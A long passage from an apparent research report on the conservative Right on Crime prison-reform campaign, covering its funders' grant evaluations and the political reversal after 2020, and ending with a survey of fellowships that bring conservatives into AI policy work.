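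Open Philanthropy's staff looked for other signs of an effect. They plotted each state's prison population and saw a meaningful change after reform in five or six states and no noticeable change in fourteen, while in four others it was too early to tell. On average, prison populations in the reform states grew relative to those in states that had not received Pew's intensive help. When the staff left out New York and California, where unusual local events had reduced prison populations, the reform states did better by 1.1 percentage points.

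Pew objected to the comparison because it worked in states whose prison populations were rising, and because its reports and conferences had also reached the comparison states. If those states had improved because of Pew, the comparison would understate its effect. That may be true, but then almost any national decline would be compatible with Pew having made a large difference. Open Philanthropy concluded that the reforms might have had a large effect or might have prevented "little, if any, growth".

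Arkansas gave reason to doubt the ten-year assumption. The state passed a reform in March 2011, and its prison population fell by almost 9 percent over the following year. In 2013 a parolee was arrested for murder after repeatedly facing felony charges without losing his parole. Although violent crime in the state had been falling, the Board of Corrections tightened its rules without new legislation, and the prison population rose 18 percent that year, the largest increase in any state in 15 years.

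### Why the estimate fell in 2017

Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant when it expired in July 2016, and explained why in May 2017. By then it could estimate what its money had added. About half of the $3 million had supported Pew's work in Alabama, Alaska, Maryland, Nebraska and Utah. Pew would have worked in all five states anyway, but the two organizations guessed that the extra money had made the reforms about 10 percent more effective. Across five states, that adds up to half of one state's reform for about $1.5 million, or about $3 million for a whole one.

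| Input | 2014 estimate | 2017 estimate | Effect on cost per prison year |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cost of reform in one state | $925,000 | $3,000,000 | 3.24 times higher |
| Average prison population per state | 29,000 | 13,000 | 2.23 times higher |
| Expected reduction in prisoners | 11% | 16% | 1.45 times lower |

Multiplying the first two changes and dividing by the third gives about 5. (One of Open Philanthropy's footnotes has 3.64 instead of 3.24, apparently a typing error, since 3.64 would give 5.6.)

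Open Philanthropy did not publish a new dollar figure, but its method can be used to calculate one. A 16 percent reduction among 13,000 prisoners for ten years is 20,800 person-years, so half the grant, $3 million, works out to $144 per person-year. The other half paid for Pew's national work. If that work achieved nothing, the whole grant cost $288 per person-year, still about 1 percent of what a year in prison costs. The revision therefore made the grant look much less exceptional, but not bad. Neither the old figure nor the new one accounts for the more serious doubt from 2014, that the reforms might have prevented little growth.

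Open Philanthropy ended the grant mainly for reasons other than the arithmetic. Generalists had chosen it while still learning about the field, and had assumed that Pew's national work (research, publications, meetings and work with national organizations) was as cost-effective as its work in the states. Chloe Cockburn, whom Open Philanthropy had since put in charge of its criminal justice grants, thought the national work was a poorer use of money than other grants she could make. Open Philanthropy also wanted to change the political landscape over a longer period.

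Pew replied that the calculation left out other states where it had worked during the grant. It supported the long-term approach but argued that its partnerships with business, faith, crime-victim and conservative leaders had already made conditions more favorable to reform. Pew's support for Right on Crime's partners was probably among the activities Open Philanthropy found hardest to value.

### Five grants for Nolan's center

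Cockburn was nevertheless willing to pay for conservative advocacy directly. In the fall of 2015 she asked Nolan what he could do with more money. By then he was running the Center for Criminal Justice Reform, later renamed the Nolan Center for Justice, at the American Conservative Union Foundation. The dates and amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation*, its later grant announcements and Good Ventures' *American Conservative Union Foundation*.

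| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| May 2016 | $200,000 | A staff member for Nolan and help with social media |
| July 2017 | $206,000 | Keeping the center's staff through 2017 |
| August 2018 | $212,000 | General work of the center |
| October 2019 | $225,000 | General work of the center |
| 2021 | $150,000 | General work of the center |
| **Total** | **$993,000** | |

Open Philanthropy made the first grant because it believed that Nolan had been central to building agreement between the parties and was missing opportunities for lack of help. It set aside $120,000 for a new employee's salary, $30,000 for benefits and $50,000 for social media contracts. The employee would represent Nolan in dealings with Congress and state officials, write up his ideas and help him keep in touch with people who attended the Conservative Political Action Conference, the American Conservative Union's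 annual gathering.

Open Philanthropy's staff had three reservations. They worried that Nolan would spend too much time on mens rea reform, which concerns the criminal intent prosecutors have to prove. The subject was popular with conservatives, but the staff doubted that it would do much to reduce incarceration. They also disagreed with the American Conservative Union on other issues, though Nolan assured them that he ran the center independently. Finally, they did not know how they would tell whether an assistant had made a difference.

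Open Philanthropy's staff planned to check on the center after six months, and again after a year to see whether it had affected federal sentencing reform. They would ask which issues it had worked on, how many supporters it had reached, and how many articles, meetings and joint letters it had produced. Open Philanthropy's 2017 renewal announcement and 2019 announcement do not give the answers. Four renewals suggest that the staff were satisfied, but they are weak evidence that the center influenced legislation. In 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act, a federal prison and sentencing law that Right on Crime supported, but the 2019 announcement does not credit the center with helping to pass it.

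### Later signatories and the states

The number of signatories grew from 35 in March 2011 to more than 60 by the time Jim DeMint joined. DeMint had been a senator from South Carolina until 2013, then president of the Heritage Foundation, and now chaired a new group, the Conservative Partnership Institute. In Right on Crime's announcement, Richard Viguerie, who had signed years earlier, called him "a conservative visionary", vouching for him as Nolan's friends had vouched for reform.

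By then many former officeholders had joined the campaign, including former attorneys general from New Mexico, Ohio and Virginia. The two most prominent, Jeb Bush and Rick Perry, both ran for president in the 2016 election, which Dagan and Teles saw as almost a complete reversal of the 1992 contest. Gingrich kept working on the issue after his own presidential campaign, and in March 2015 he hosted a conference on it with Van Jones, a liberal activist.

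After the separate Texas launch in February 2011, the campaign's work in the states is hard to distinguish from Pew's. The DeMint announcement praised Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Mississippi, South Dakota and Georgia for leading on reform. All six had received help from Pew or its partners in the justice reinvestment program. Pew or the Council of State Governments sent analysts to work out what should be in a bill, at little or no cost to the state. Right on Crime and the state think tanks could then vouch for the bill to Republican legislators.

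Georgia is the best-documented example. Its Republican governor, Nathan Deal, strongly supported reform before he invited Pew. But Jay Neal, the state representative who proposed bringing Pew in and then sponsored the bill, told Open Philanthropy that a conference Pew sponsored had interested him in the subject. His account calls for some caution because Pew had referred Open Philanthropy to him, and he credited a conference rather than a list of famous names. Deal evidently did not consider the reforms a liability, since he mentioned them in his closing statement at a televised debate during his 2014 re-election campaign.

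### Whether signatures led to jobs

In May 2016, more than five years after the launch, Nolan still had no personal staff, although he had recruited the campaign's best-known signatories. Their support had not led to any hires for him, and he got an assistant only when a funder offered to pay for one. The Public Welfare Foundation's annual grant to TPPF would have covered about one such hire, at $150,000 a year for salary and benefits. David Safavian was leading the center with Nolan by the time of the 2017 renewal, but Open Philanthropy does not say whether its first grant had paid for his job.

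Right on Crime itself created some jobs. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *John Koufos* describes Koufos as the campaign's former national director of re-entry initiatives, who also ran a program called Safe Streets & Second Chances. The foundation's current staff list includes at least three people with Right on Crime in their titles: Brett Tolman, executive director; Rachel Wright, national policy director; and Carley Widner, a digital marketing manager. Tolman also signed the Statement of Principles, but his experience as a federal prosecutor qualified him for the job regardless.

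Brooke Rollins, an early signatory and TPPF's president at the launch, had the most successful career. She became an assistant to President Trump and acting director of the White House Domestic Policy Council, according to LittleSis, a watchdog database. Kevin Roberts, another former head of TPPF, became president of the Heritage Foundation. Running a large conservative think tank is enough to explain both appointments. But Rollins's appointment shows that a conservative could publicly support prison reform and still get a senior job in a Republican White House, which might have reassured a younger person considering the field.

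Ed Corrigan, who signed alongside DeMint, came closest to the kind of policy talent a Senate office needs. He had been executive director of the Senate Steering Committee, the caucus of conservative senators, from 2003 to 2012, and later a vice president at Heritage. But he had done that work before he signed. With that background he could recommend people for jobs, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Right on Crime asked him to.

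MacArthur wanted articles, podcasts and talks, and the Public Welfare Foundation wanted support from conservative audiences. Open Philanthropy paid for a job, but its questions for Nolan were about his reach and influence. None of the funders' grant descriptions sets a target for training conservatives or placing them in legislative offices, so the grants provide no count of people who entered the field because of the campaign.

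The campaign may have had little need for conservative policy experts, because Pew and its partners employed their own. In 2009, when demand outgrew what its partners could handle, Pew began building a staff to work directly with states. By early 2015 it had hired Craig Prins and Phil Stevenson from state government, where both had learned the subject. Prins had worked with Pew while he was director of Oregon's Criminal Justice Commission, and Stevenson had run the statistical center at Arizona's commission.

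## The campaign when crime returned to politics, 2016 to 2026

In September 2015 several Republican candidates for president were on record as criminal justice reformers. Dagan and Teles still advised other activists not to expect the same success, because the prison reformers had enjoyed conditions that few causes share. They described three:

1. Voters had stopped worrying about crime. A Republican who softened his position was no longer giving up a winning issue or inviting certain attack.
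2. Reformers could present their proposals as limits on government. Republicans were growing more hostile to state power, and reformers could turn that hostility on prisons.
3. No powerful group in the party blocked the change. Police and prosecutors opposed much of it, but they did not anchor the party as opponents of abortion or the extractive industries did.

Dagan and Teles therefore recommended issues that activists could frame as a defense of individual liberty, such as surveillance, military spending and the militarization of police. They thought the approach was unlikely to work for causes that needed more regulation, taxes or spending, such as President Obama's Affordable Care Act and measures against global warming. On such issues, they wrote, a coalition within a single party was the only way forward. Most proposals on AI risk would also need more regulation, taxes or spending.

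Global warming is an imperfect example because the energy companies' opposition meant that it failed the third condition as well as the second. The case therefore does not show whether a call for regulation alone would have defeated the cause.

### Trump and the party's cue-makers

Donald Trump's first presidential campaign put the first two conditions in doubt. He said crime was rising, promised to back the police, and had little interest in shrinking government. In the summer of 2016, the conservative writer David Frum asked Teles in *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime* (2016) whether the change on prisons would survive Trump.

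Teles called a party position "anchored" if a major group in the party's coalition insists on it, as social conservatives insist on opposing abortion. He called a position "opportunistic" if it belongs to the party's identity but no organized group insists on it. Toughness on crime was opportunistic, so it could change when the party's "cue-makers", the leaders whom politicians and voters trusted to define conservatism, signaled that a new position was orthodox. Identity vouching depended on these leaders' authority, which Trump had shaken, and Teles called his own theory a "pre-Trump" model of the party. He compared conservative prison reform to Humpty Dumpty, saying it might not go back together again.

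Frum thought that the authority had always been weaker than it looked. In his view, the protesters who turned against Obama in 2009 used libertarian-sounding language because they knew no other. They had no charismatic leader, which left them open to capture by well-funded groups that did oppose big government but never represented them very well. When Trump offered these voters something else, they took it. Teles mostly agreed. He said voters kept telling pollsters that criminal laws were too lenient, but no longer cared enough to punish a politician who disagreed.

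The 2016 primaries are weak evidence of how Republican voters viewed prison policy. Jeb Bush and Rick Perry had both signed the Statement of Principles and lost to Trump, but voters had many other reasons to prefer him.

Teles also expected reform to continue in states such as Georgia and Texas, where politicians had learned that they would not take the blame for a rise in crime. He was more worried about Congress and about states that had not started reforming.

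Congress soon proved him too pessimistic by passing the First Step Act in 2018. The act expanded programs to reduce reoffending, let federal inmates earn more time off for good behavior and shortened some mandatory drug sentences. Marc Levin recalls in Washington Monthly's *Criminal Justice Reform Isn't Dead* (2026) that Trump pressed reluctant Senate leaders to bring the bill to a vote, then signed it. Ja'Ron Smith (2024), who worked on the bill in Trump's administration, told a Senate committee that the Fraternal Order of Police and the International Association of Chiefs of Police had supported it. He also named Right on Crime among the right-of-center groups involved.

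The third condition evidently still held in 2018, since two of the main police organizations sided with the reformers. Trump's support suggests that he had taken over the cue-makers' role without rejecting their prison policy, at least for the moment. But a policy is less secure when it depends on one politician's approval than when a whole movement regards it as its own.

### The return to tougher sentencing

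Homicide rose sharply in 2020. That year a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and some protesters called for defunding or abolishing the police. Levin argues that these calls made it easier for opponents to lump modest reforms together with abolition. Republicans began to campaign on crime again.

By about 2022, few Republicans still boasted of the First Step Act. Brett Tolman, Right on Crime's executive director, thought as many people wanted reform as before, "but I think their voices are quiet now," according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Three Years Later, Republicans Stop Touting First Step Act*. Jillian Snider of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that had worked with the campaign on jails, said officials feared being blamed if crime kept rising. Charles Fain Lehman of the right-leaning Manhattan Institute told Jane Coaston of the New York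 Times that reform had gained support on the right because the fall in crime looked likely to last and people thought they could tolerate slightly less punishment.

Louisiana shows how quickly a Republican legislature could turn against criminal justice reform. In 2017 it passed a justice reinvestment law intended to keep prison space for violent offenders. The state's auditor reported in February 2024 that the law had largely worked, despite a flawed start. The prison population had fallen, violent offenders made up a larger share of it, and the state had saved $152.7 million. According to Reason's *Red States Are Reversing Criminal Justice Reform*, Right on Crime urged lawmakers to consider the auditor's findings.

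They did not take the advice. Jeff Landry, the new Republican governor, called a special session, and the legislature eliminated parole, cut the credits that inmates could earn toward early release and allowed prosecutors to charge 17-year-olds as adults. Landry had cited crime figures from 2021 and 2022 but not from 2023, when homicides fell significantly in New Orleans and Baton Rouge. Lawmakers voted before budget analysts worked out the cost. The lowest estimate was about $30 million a year.

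Kentucky's legislature overrode a Democratic governor's veto to pass the Safer Kentucky Act, which requires life without parole after a third violent felony. A Kentucky research group expected that provision and a broader definition of "violent offender" to cost more than $800 million over ten years.

Right on Crime had relied on the cost argument since its launch. In Louisiana it could cite audited savings from that state, which were better evidence than the avoided costs it had claimed for Texas. It still lost in 2024, when lawmakers who wanted to look tough were evidently willing to spend the money.

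Other states kept passing reforms. Levin's list for 2025 includes a Georgia law that protects survivors of domestic violence from harsh sentences for crimes connected with the abuse, an independent office to oversee Arizona's prisons, and more opportunities for Oklahoma prisoners to earn credit toward release. Under a Republican governor, Virginia made it easier to end probation early, although Teles had found Republican leaders there hostile to reform in 2016.

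Teles was therefore right about Georgia, but the record elsewhere does not divide neatly between states that started early and those that did not. According to *Criminal Justice Reform Didn't End*, an article in Just Security, reform has moved to the states and become more incremental.

### The conservative case against the campaign

Some conservatives had opposed the campaign before crime rose. In *The Beguiling Myth of "Mass Incarceration"*, a review of Dagan and Teles's book, Mark Pulliam (2016) accused reform-minded conservatives of adopting the left's language and its account of prisons. He noted that Right on Crime's allies included the ACLU and George Soros's Open Society Institute.

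Pulliam's argument, as published in Law & Liberty, relies on the criminologist Barry Latzer. Violent crime rose by more than 350 percent between 1960 and 1990, and punishment became less likely during the early part of that rise. Of every 1,000 people arrested for serious crimes in 1965, 261 went to prison, but by 1970 only 170 did. Murderers released in 1960 had served a median of 4.3 years, compared with 3.5 years for those released in 1970. Crime fell after states began sending more people to prison for longer. Pulliam concluded that tough sentencing had created the calm that allowed conservatives to criticize it.

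Latzer also disputed the idea that prisons were full of harmless drug users. He counted about 208,000 people in prison for drug crimes at the end of 2013, fewer than a quarter of them for possession alone. In federal prisons, 99.5 percent of drug offenders were traffickers. If violent crime accounts for most imprisonment, no state can reduce its prison population much by releasing only minor offenders.

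Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation, where Edwin Meese had long worked, added an argument about victims. The foundation's *The Myth of Mass Incarceration* cites the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who wrote that Black Americans suffer more from under-enforcement of the law than from over-enforcement. On this view, reformers who object to the racial makeup of prisons overlook prisoners' victims.

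Pulliam's figures on drug offenders fairly correct much of what people on both left and right say about prisons. They are a weaker objection to the Statement of Principles, whose signatories accept prison for dangerous offenders and never mention race. Left-wing critics of the Texas reform had drawn a similar conclusion from the makeup of prisons, but they wanted shorter sentences for violent crimes too.

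The figures on punishment in the 1960s are harder to interpret. Latzer writes that "as crime rose the criminal-justice system caved," which implies that leniency was partly a result of the crime wave. Leniency may then have made the wave worse, but the trends in crime and punishment alone cannot show by how much.

Pulliam acknowledged that Right on Crime "by no means advocates emptying the nation's prisons." His deeper objection was that it treated rehabilitation as a goal and no longer regarded punishment as an end in itself. Statistics cannot settle that disagreement, because Pulliam believed criminals deserve punishment whether or not it deters or reforms them, while the campaign judged prison by its results for the money spent.

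In an article ten years later, Levin answers most of these points without mentioning Pulliam. He argues that high incarceration is not an American tradition for conservatives to defend, since the country's rate was close to western Europe's until the early 1970s and is now four to seven times as high. This is his weaker argument, because those years of low incarceration include the first decade of the crime wave.

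His stronger argument is about deterrence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin found in a review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than a longer sentence does, and the National Academy of Sciences found diminishing returns from lengthening sentences that are already long. Levin accepts that imprisoning violent offenders prevents crimes while they are inside. A conservative who accepts this evidence could spend more on detectives before spending more on prison cells.

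### How Right on Crime adapted

By then Levin had left TPPF and become chief policy counsel of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank. Tolman now leads Right on Crime, with Nikki Pressley as his deputy. The organization's profile of him, *Brett Tolman*, describes him as a leading figure in drafting and passing the First Step Act.

The Texas legislature meets every two years, and Right on Crime publishes an agenda for each session. The table compares priorities from its 2023, 2025 and 2027 agendas.

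| Session | Examples from the agenda |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Make it harder for the state to seize property; end arrests for offenses that carry no jail time; give juvenile offenders a second look; limit convictions for crimes committed by an accomplice |
| 2025 | Solve more violent crimes; let judges deny bail to defendants who seriously threaten public safety |
| 2027 | Make prosecutors show grand juries evidence in the suspect's favor; move oversight of bail bondsmen to the insurance department; act against prosecutors who fail to prosecute serious crimes |

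Right on Crime's shift in 2025 was partly a change in emphasis. Its agenda for that year pointed out that Texas police had solved only about 50 percent of murders and 18 percent of rapes in 2022. But according to the campaign's own account, its staff also testified for changes to grand juries and for earlier parole hearings for people who had committed crimes as juveniles.

On bail, the campaign supported a cause that already had powerful sponsors. TDCAA, the association of Texas prosecutors, credits Senator Joan Huffman and Governor Greg Abbott with passing bail measures in 2025 after three failed sessions. One was a proposed constitutional amendment that would let judges deny bail to people accused of certain violent crimes.

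Texas also created a grant program in 2025 to help police solve violent crimes. The legislature has not yet funded it and cannot do so before the session that begins in January 2027. Right on Crime's agenda for that session, published on April 7, 2026, does not include a request for the money.

The three items on the Right on Crime agenda for 2027 are an odd mix. The grand jury proposal would restrain prosecutors who charge people too readily. The proposal on bondsmen would regulate a private business more closely. The last would discipline prosecutors who charge too few people, whom the Texas Public Policy Foundation calls "rogue prosecutors" in its own version. A conservative can defend each as a matter of accountability, but none has much to do with reducing the use of prison, which was the subject of the 2007 reform.

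The campaign kept working with its old allies. In 2025 it joined 13 other organizations, including the ACLU and the group behind the Conservative Political Action Conference, in backing a set of shared principles on criminal justice, according to an announcement by JustLeadershipUSA (2025), one of the 14. Its recent work in the states includes testimony for a pilot program to help women leaving prison.

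### Which signatories stayed

None of the best-known signatories appears to have publicly renounced the Statement. Grover Norquist, Tony Perkins, Richard Viguerie, Pat Nolan and William Bennett are all still listed in Right on Crime's *Principles Signatories*. That is weak evidence of commitment, because someone who has lost interest has little reason to ask to be removed.

Newt Gingrich, who is still a signatory, interviewed Tolman on Gingrich 360's podcast *Episode 687*, where they discussed parole and the Safer Supervision Act, a bill that would let people on federal supervision apply to finish early if they behave well. The Faith and Freedom Coalition, founded by signatory Ralph Reed, joined the 2025 principles, as did ALEC, which is led by signatory Lisa Nelson. In December 2025, ALEC also adopted Georgia's law on abuse survivors as a model for other states.

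Meese is a more ambiguous case. In March 2024, Zack Smith (2024), a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation legal center named after Meese, argued in *The Myth of Mass Incarceration Remains Strong* that the country does not imprison people needlessly. Smith's view is not evidence that Meese changed his own, but it does show that Meese's signature had not settled the question even among the center's lawyers.

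It is harder to establish which supporters fell silent, because Tolman named nobody when he said they had gone quiet. The signatories' silence could mean fear, boredom or work on other issues. The loudest opponents, Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, had never belonged to the reform coalition, as its advocates pointed out to The New York Times, and Cotton had voted against the First Step Act. Tolman told the newspaper that "roughly the same crowd has just gotten louder."

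### What the endorsements bound

The Statement required nothing of elected officials, and the votes in Louisiana and Kentucky show that it did not restrain them. Some opponents still thought the campaign had too much influence over legislators. While Joe Biden was president, Daniel Horowitz complained in The Blaze's *Why is the GOP still pushing the left's decarceration agenda?* that Republicans ran advertisements about a "Biden crime wave" and then passed lenient bills.

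Horowitz cited Mississippi, where the Senate had voted for mandatory minimum sentences for car theft with every Republican's support, but lobbying by reform groups gutted the bill before it reached the governor. The legislature then expanded parole, which Right on Crime had championed. He also cited the U.S. House Judiciary Committee's 23 to 0 vote to stop judges from lengthening defendants' sentences based on charges on which a jury had acquitted them. He noted that four Republicans who might have objected were absent.

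Horowitz opposed the campaign, so he had no reason to flatter it, though he had some reason to exaggerate its power. His examples suggest that its influence lasted longest on technical bills that few voters followed, where a lobbyist with a conservative reputation could still reassure legislators. Such reassurance had little effect in Louisiana, where the governor had called a special session on crime.

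Congress has also moved toward harsher laws in Washington, D.C., where it has direct power. *Bad Omens* (Staudt, 2026) reports that about a dozen bills on the D.C. justice system had gone through House committees by March 2026, including bills to repeal the city's bail reform and toughen mandatory minimums.

Polls give little evidence that the endorsements committed voters to reform. A 2023 op-ed in The Washington Times cited a survey in which 86 percent of Republicans said the First Step Act reflected their views. The Adams Project, which conducted the survey, promotes this kind of criminal justice policy, so the figure warrants caution. In an NPR poll that The Spectator cited before the 2024 primaries, 80 percent of Republicans said crime was a real threat in communities. Both results could be accurate, since a voter can approve of a reform law and still respond to a candidate who warns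 about crime. Neither poll measured whether Gingrich or Meese had influenced anyone.

Crime has since fallen again. The Council on Criminal Justice reported that homicide dropped 21 percent in 2025, after sharp declines in the two previous years. Levin expects this to help reformers, because legislatures are more likely to pass reforms when crime is falling. But the effect may take time. In the 1990s, many voters kept naming crime as the country's most important problem for several years after it began to fall.

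Some conservatives want to roll back the past decade's reforms, and Faria (2026), in *Career criminals roaming free is even a problem in deep-red Texas*, called in July for a national movement to do so. That fall Trump invoked Willie Horton to attack Roy Cooper, the former North Carolina governor running for the Senate as a Democrat, over the killing of a Ukrainian refugee on a Charlotte train. The accused man had been free while awaiting trial on a misdemeanor charge, but Lartey (2026), in *'Willie Horton' Is Back. Criminal Justice Reform Never Left*, points out that there is no evidence Cooper's policies were responsible. Meanwhile, Trump's administration was applying the First Step Act more aggressively, according to Levin, and the federal prison population had fallen by more than 4,000 in 2025.

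## Programs that bring conservatives into AI policy, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. Four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative. About 55 percent of the researchers and 80 percent of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, according to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

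The company's better-known figure, that more than 98 percent of respondents were not conservative, combines the two surveys. Two-thirds of those respondents did not work on alignment. Among the alignment researchers alone, about 3 percent were conservative.

Even that number is rough. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular in the field. A conservative who worked on AI safety but did not read those sites would probably have missed the survey. Some of the researchers worked in Britain or France, where "conservative" has a somewhat different meaning than in Washington. Others wrote in their own political labels, which AE Studio grouped under "Other".

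The surveys also left out most of the people who matter for legislation, such as the congressional aides, agency officials and think-tank analysts who work on AI risk. Conservatives probably make up more than 3 percent of this group, since Republican offices mostly hire Republicans, but nobody appears to have measured their share.

AE Studio also asked alignment researchers and effective altruists about their moral values. Both groups placed little value on tradition. Their views on liberty varied widely, though alignment researchers leaned toward it and effective altruists leaned away. A libertarian might feel more at home among alignment researchers than a religious conservative would. In prison reform, however, evangelicals had made conservatives more open to the cause, and most conservatives ignored the libertarians.

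### The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a nonprofit think tank that began in Silicon Valley and is now based on Capitol Hill, runs the main program for conservatives. FAI started working on AI policy in April 2023 and nearly tripled its staff in 2025. Its president, Zach Graves, wrote in FAI's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025) that it was becoming "the center-right's primary vehicle" for shaping the country's technology and industry.

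FAI launched the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2025 as a six-week course of seminars and simulations. It lengthened the course to eight weeks for a second cohort of 20 fellows in early 2026. A third cohort of 20 met from May 29 to July 24, 2026.

Fellows keep their jobs. They attend one session a week in downtown Washington, over a Friday lunch or a Tuesday dinner, and go on one weekend retreat. The sessions and reading take two to four hours in a normal week. Each fellow also writes a two-page policy memo or completes a similar project, with a mentor's advice. FAI pays for meals and the retreat and offers a $1,500 stipend, though ethics rules may bar some government employees from accepting it.

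In its call for applications to the third cohort of the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) invites early- and mid-career analysts, advocates, lawyers, government employees and technology workers to apply. Strong applicants can explain how AI policy connects to their professional goals, handle complicated policy questions, and point to relevant study or work. They need no technical background. FAI describes the fellowship as a program for conservatives, but its advice on what makes a strong application does not mention political views, and fellows do not have to sign a statement.

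The course covers six topics:

- how AI works, as far as a policymaker needs to know
- national security and defense
- energy supply and the revival of American industry
- computer chips, export controls and competition with China
- jobs and the economy
- the effects of AI on children and families

FAI promised the third cohort more than ten speakers but did not name them in the call. According to its *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026), the second cohort heard from experts on compute governance (controlling access to the computing power that advanced AI requires). Other speakers discussed AI's energy needs, social effects and national security threats.

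### Who pays for it

FAI does not name a funder for the fellowship in its call for applications or its quarterly updates. Stipends for a cohort of 20 would cost at most $30,000, not including meals, the retreat and staff time.

Open Philanthropy, which had paid for Pat Nolan's staff at the American Conservative Union Foundation, also gave FAI $552,500 for research and advocacy on AI safety policy, according to its *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*. It then gave FAI $423,500 as an "exit grant", which usually means a funder is ending its support. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* describes this money as operational support. The two grants total $976,000, close to the $993,000 that Nolan's center received, but neither grant description mentions the fellowship.

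LittleSis lists four other donors to FAI: the Hewlett, Sarah Scaife, Walton Family and Bradley foundations. It calls Scaife a "conservative funding juggernaut" but does not link any of the four to a particular program, so it is unclear whether the fellowship depends on funders from outside the conservative movement, as Right on Crime partly did.

### Where the fellows work

FAI lists 38 fellows from the first two cohorts with their job titles. The table groups them by employer.

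| Employer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2026 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Congressional offices and committees | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| White House, federal agencies and commissions | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Other employers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **18** | **20** | **38** |

Three of the fellows work for the Senate Commerce Committee, one of them as its general counsel. Others work for Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, Cynthia Lummis and Todd Young. Three are at the Heritage Foundation and two at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Most of the fellows do the kind of daily policy work that AE Studio wanted more conservatives to do.

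Only four of the 38 have "AI" in their job titles. They work at the Federal Reserve, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Senator Eric Schmitt's office and the America First Policy Institute. Many of the others probably handle AI alongside other subjects, as legislative assistants usually do. An assistant who covers a dozen other issues may have only a few hours a week for AI, but a committee's general counsel can greatly influence a bill in that time.

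### The Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship

On November 2, 2026, FAI renamed its AI policy program "Super Intelligence Policy". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond, who directs the program, defines super intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and may soon surpass people at every mental task. He thinks today's most advanced models already qualify. He argues that rules for such systems should be treated as a separate subject rather than an extension of older debates about social media algorithms.

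FAI now offers a Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship, with a first cohort in the winter of 2027. Applications closed on October 30, 2026. It appears to be the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship under a new name, although Hammond's announcement does not mention the change. The length, stipend, memo and six topics are the same, except that "SI" replaces "AI" in the topics. FAI still describes it as a program for conservative policy professionals.

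The Foundation for American Innovation names four speakers for its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*: Hammond; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir; Alexei Bulazel, senior director for cyber at the National Security Council; and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A junior aide would have few other chances to spend an evening with a White House official responsible for cyber policy.

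The selection criteria are also more detailed. FAI looks for people who can recognize tradeoffs, engage seriously with opposing views, and have shown initiative or leadership. It welcomes technology workers who want to move into policy. The earlier call also invited technology workers, but did not mention changing careers.

### MATS, R Street and the joint programs

Hammond also supervises researchers at MATS, which pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced mentors. MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists seven projects a researcher could take on with him. One is "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement." Others include outside audits of AI companies and ways to prevent AI from concentrating power.

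Hammond wants researchers who write well and know the basics of public policy and economics, preferably with a technical background or an interest in national policy. They do not have to be conservative, so the project could produce a plan for placing conservatives without placing any, and a researcher might choose a different project. Still, the project's inclusion on the list shows that someone within the AI safety field's training system sees the shortage of conservatives as a problem to work on.

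The R Street Institute, which had worked with Right on Crime on jails, runs a course on AI policy for congressional staff. The institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes the second round, which met on six Thursday evenings from June 18 to July 23, 2026. Each two-hour session began with drinks, followed by an off-the-record discussion. The sample syllabus starts with an introduction to AI, then covers regulation, cybersecurity and national security, elections and free speech, energy, and public health.

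R Street's fellowship is open to policy staff from both parties and both houses, so it is not strictly a program for conservatives. But R Street tells applicants that they will examine AI through a "market-oriented lens", with recurring themes including competition, consumer choice and the dangers of government "picking winners and losers". Fellows from either party will hear mainly R Street's research and opinions.

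FAI also runs two programs with organizations that are not conservative. The first is a workshop with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps people find work in technology policy. Horizon's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) invited people of all backgrounds to Washington for August 21 to 23, with travel and lodging paid. Participants could meet hiring managers and hear about open jobs. Horizon says many past participants have gone on to other programs, including FAI's fellowship.

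The second is the AI Policy Leadership Network, which FAI started in early 2026 with Horizon and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its nearly 40 members come from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. They attend private dinners with senior people in AI policy, and in the spring they traveled to San Francisco to meet people developing advanced AI, according to FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

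### AI risk or markets

MATS is the only one of these programs whose main purpose is to reduce AI risk. R Street teaches AI policy from a market standpoint. FAI's fellowships fall somewhere between the two.

Much of FAI's course concerns American strength in energy, industry, chips and competition with China. The session on national security can cover the misuse of AI, and compute governance is one of the main proposals for reducing AI risk. But none of the six topics is loss of control, and "Safety & Family" is about children and the family. Fellows may still hear about loss of control from a speaker. Hammond told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government had to act quickly to monitor what advanced systems could do, and in his announcement he warns about AI agents with "secret loyalties" inside government computers.

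FAI's staff generally want to manage these risks without stopping development. At a public debate in Chicago, research fellow Blaine Dillingham argued against pausing development of the most advanced models. FAI's leaders have also campaigned for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, because AI could help someone make a biological weapon. A conservative could learn from FAI to take misuse seriously and still oppose much of what AI safety advocates propose.

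This may give such advocates reason to hesitate before paying for the course, but it probably also helps FAI attract fellows. An aide to a Republican senator can more easily tell the office about a course on chips and China than about one on human extinction.

### How the programs compare with Right on Crime

| Program | Host | Who can take part | What participants commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
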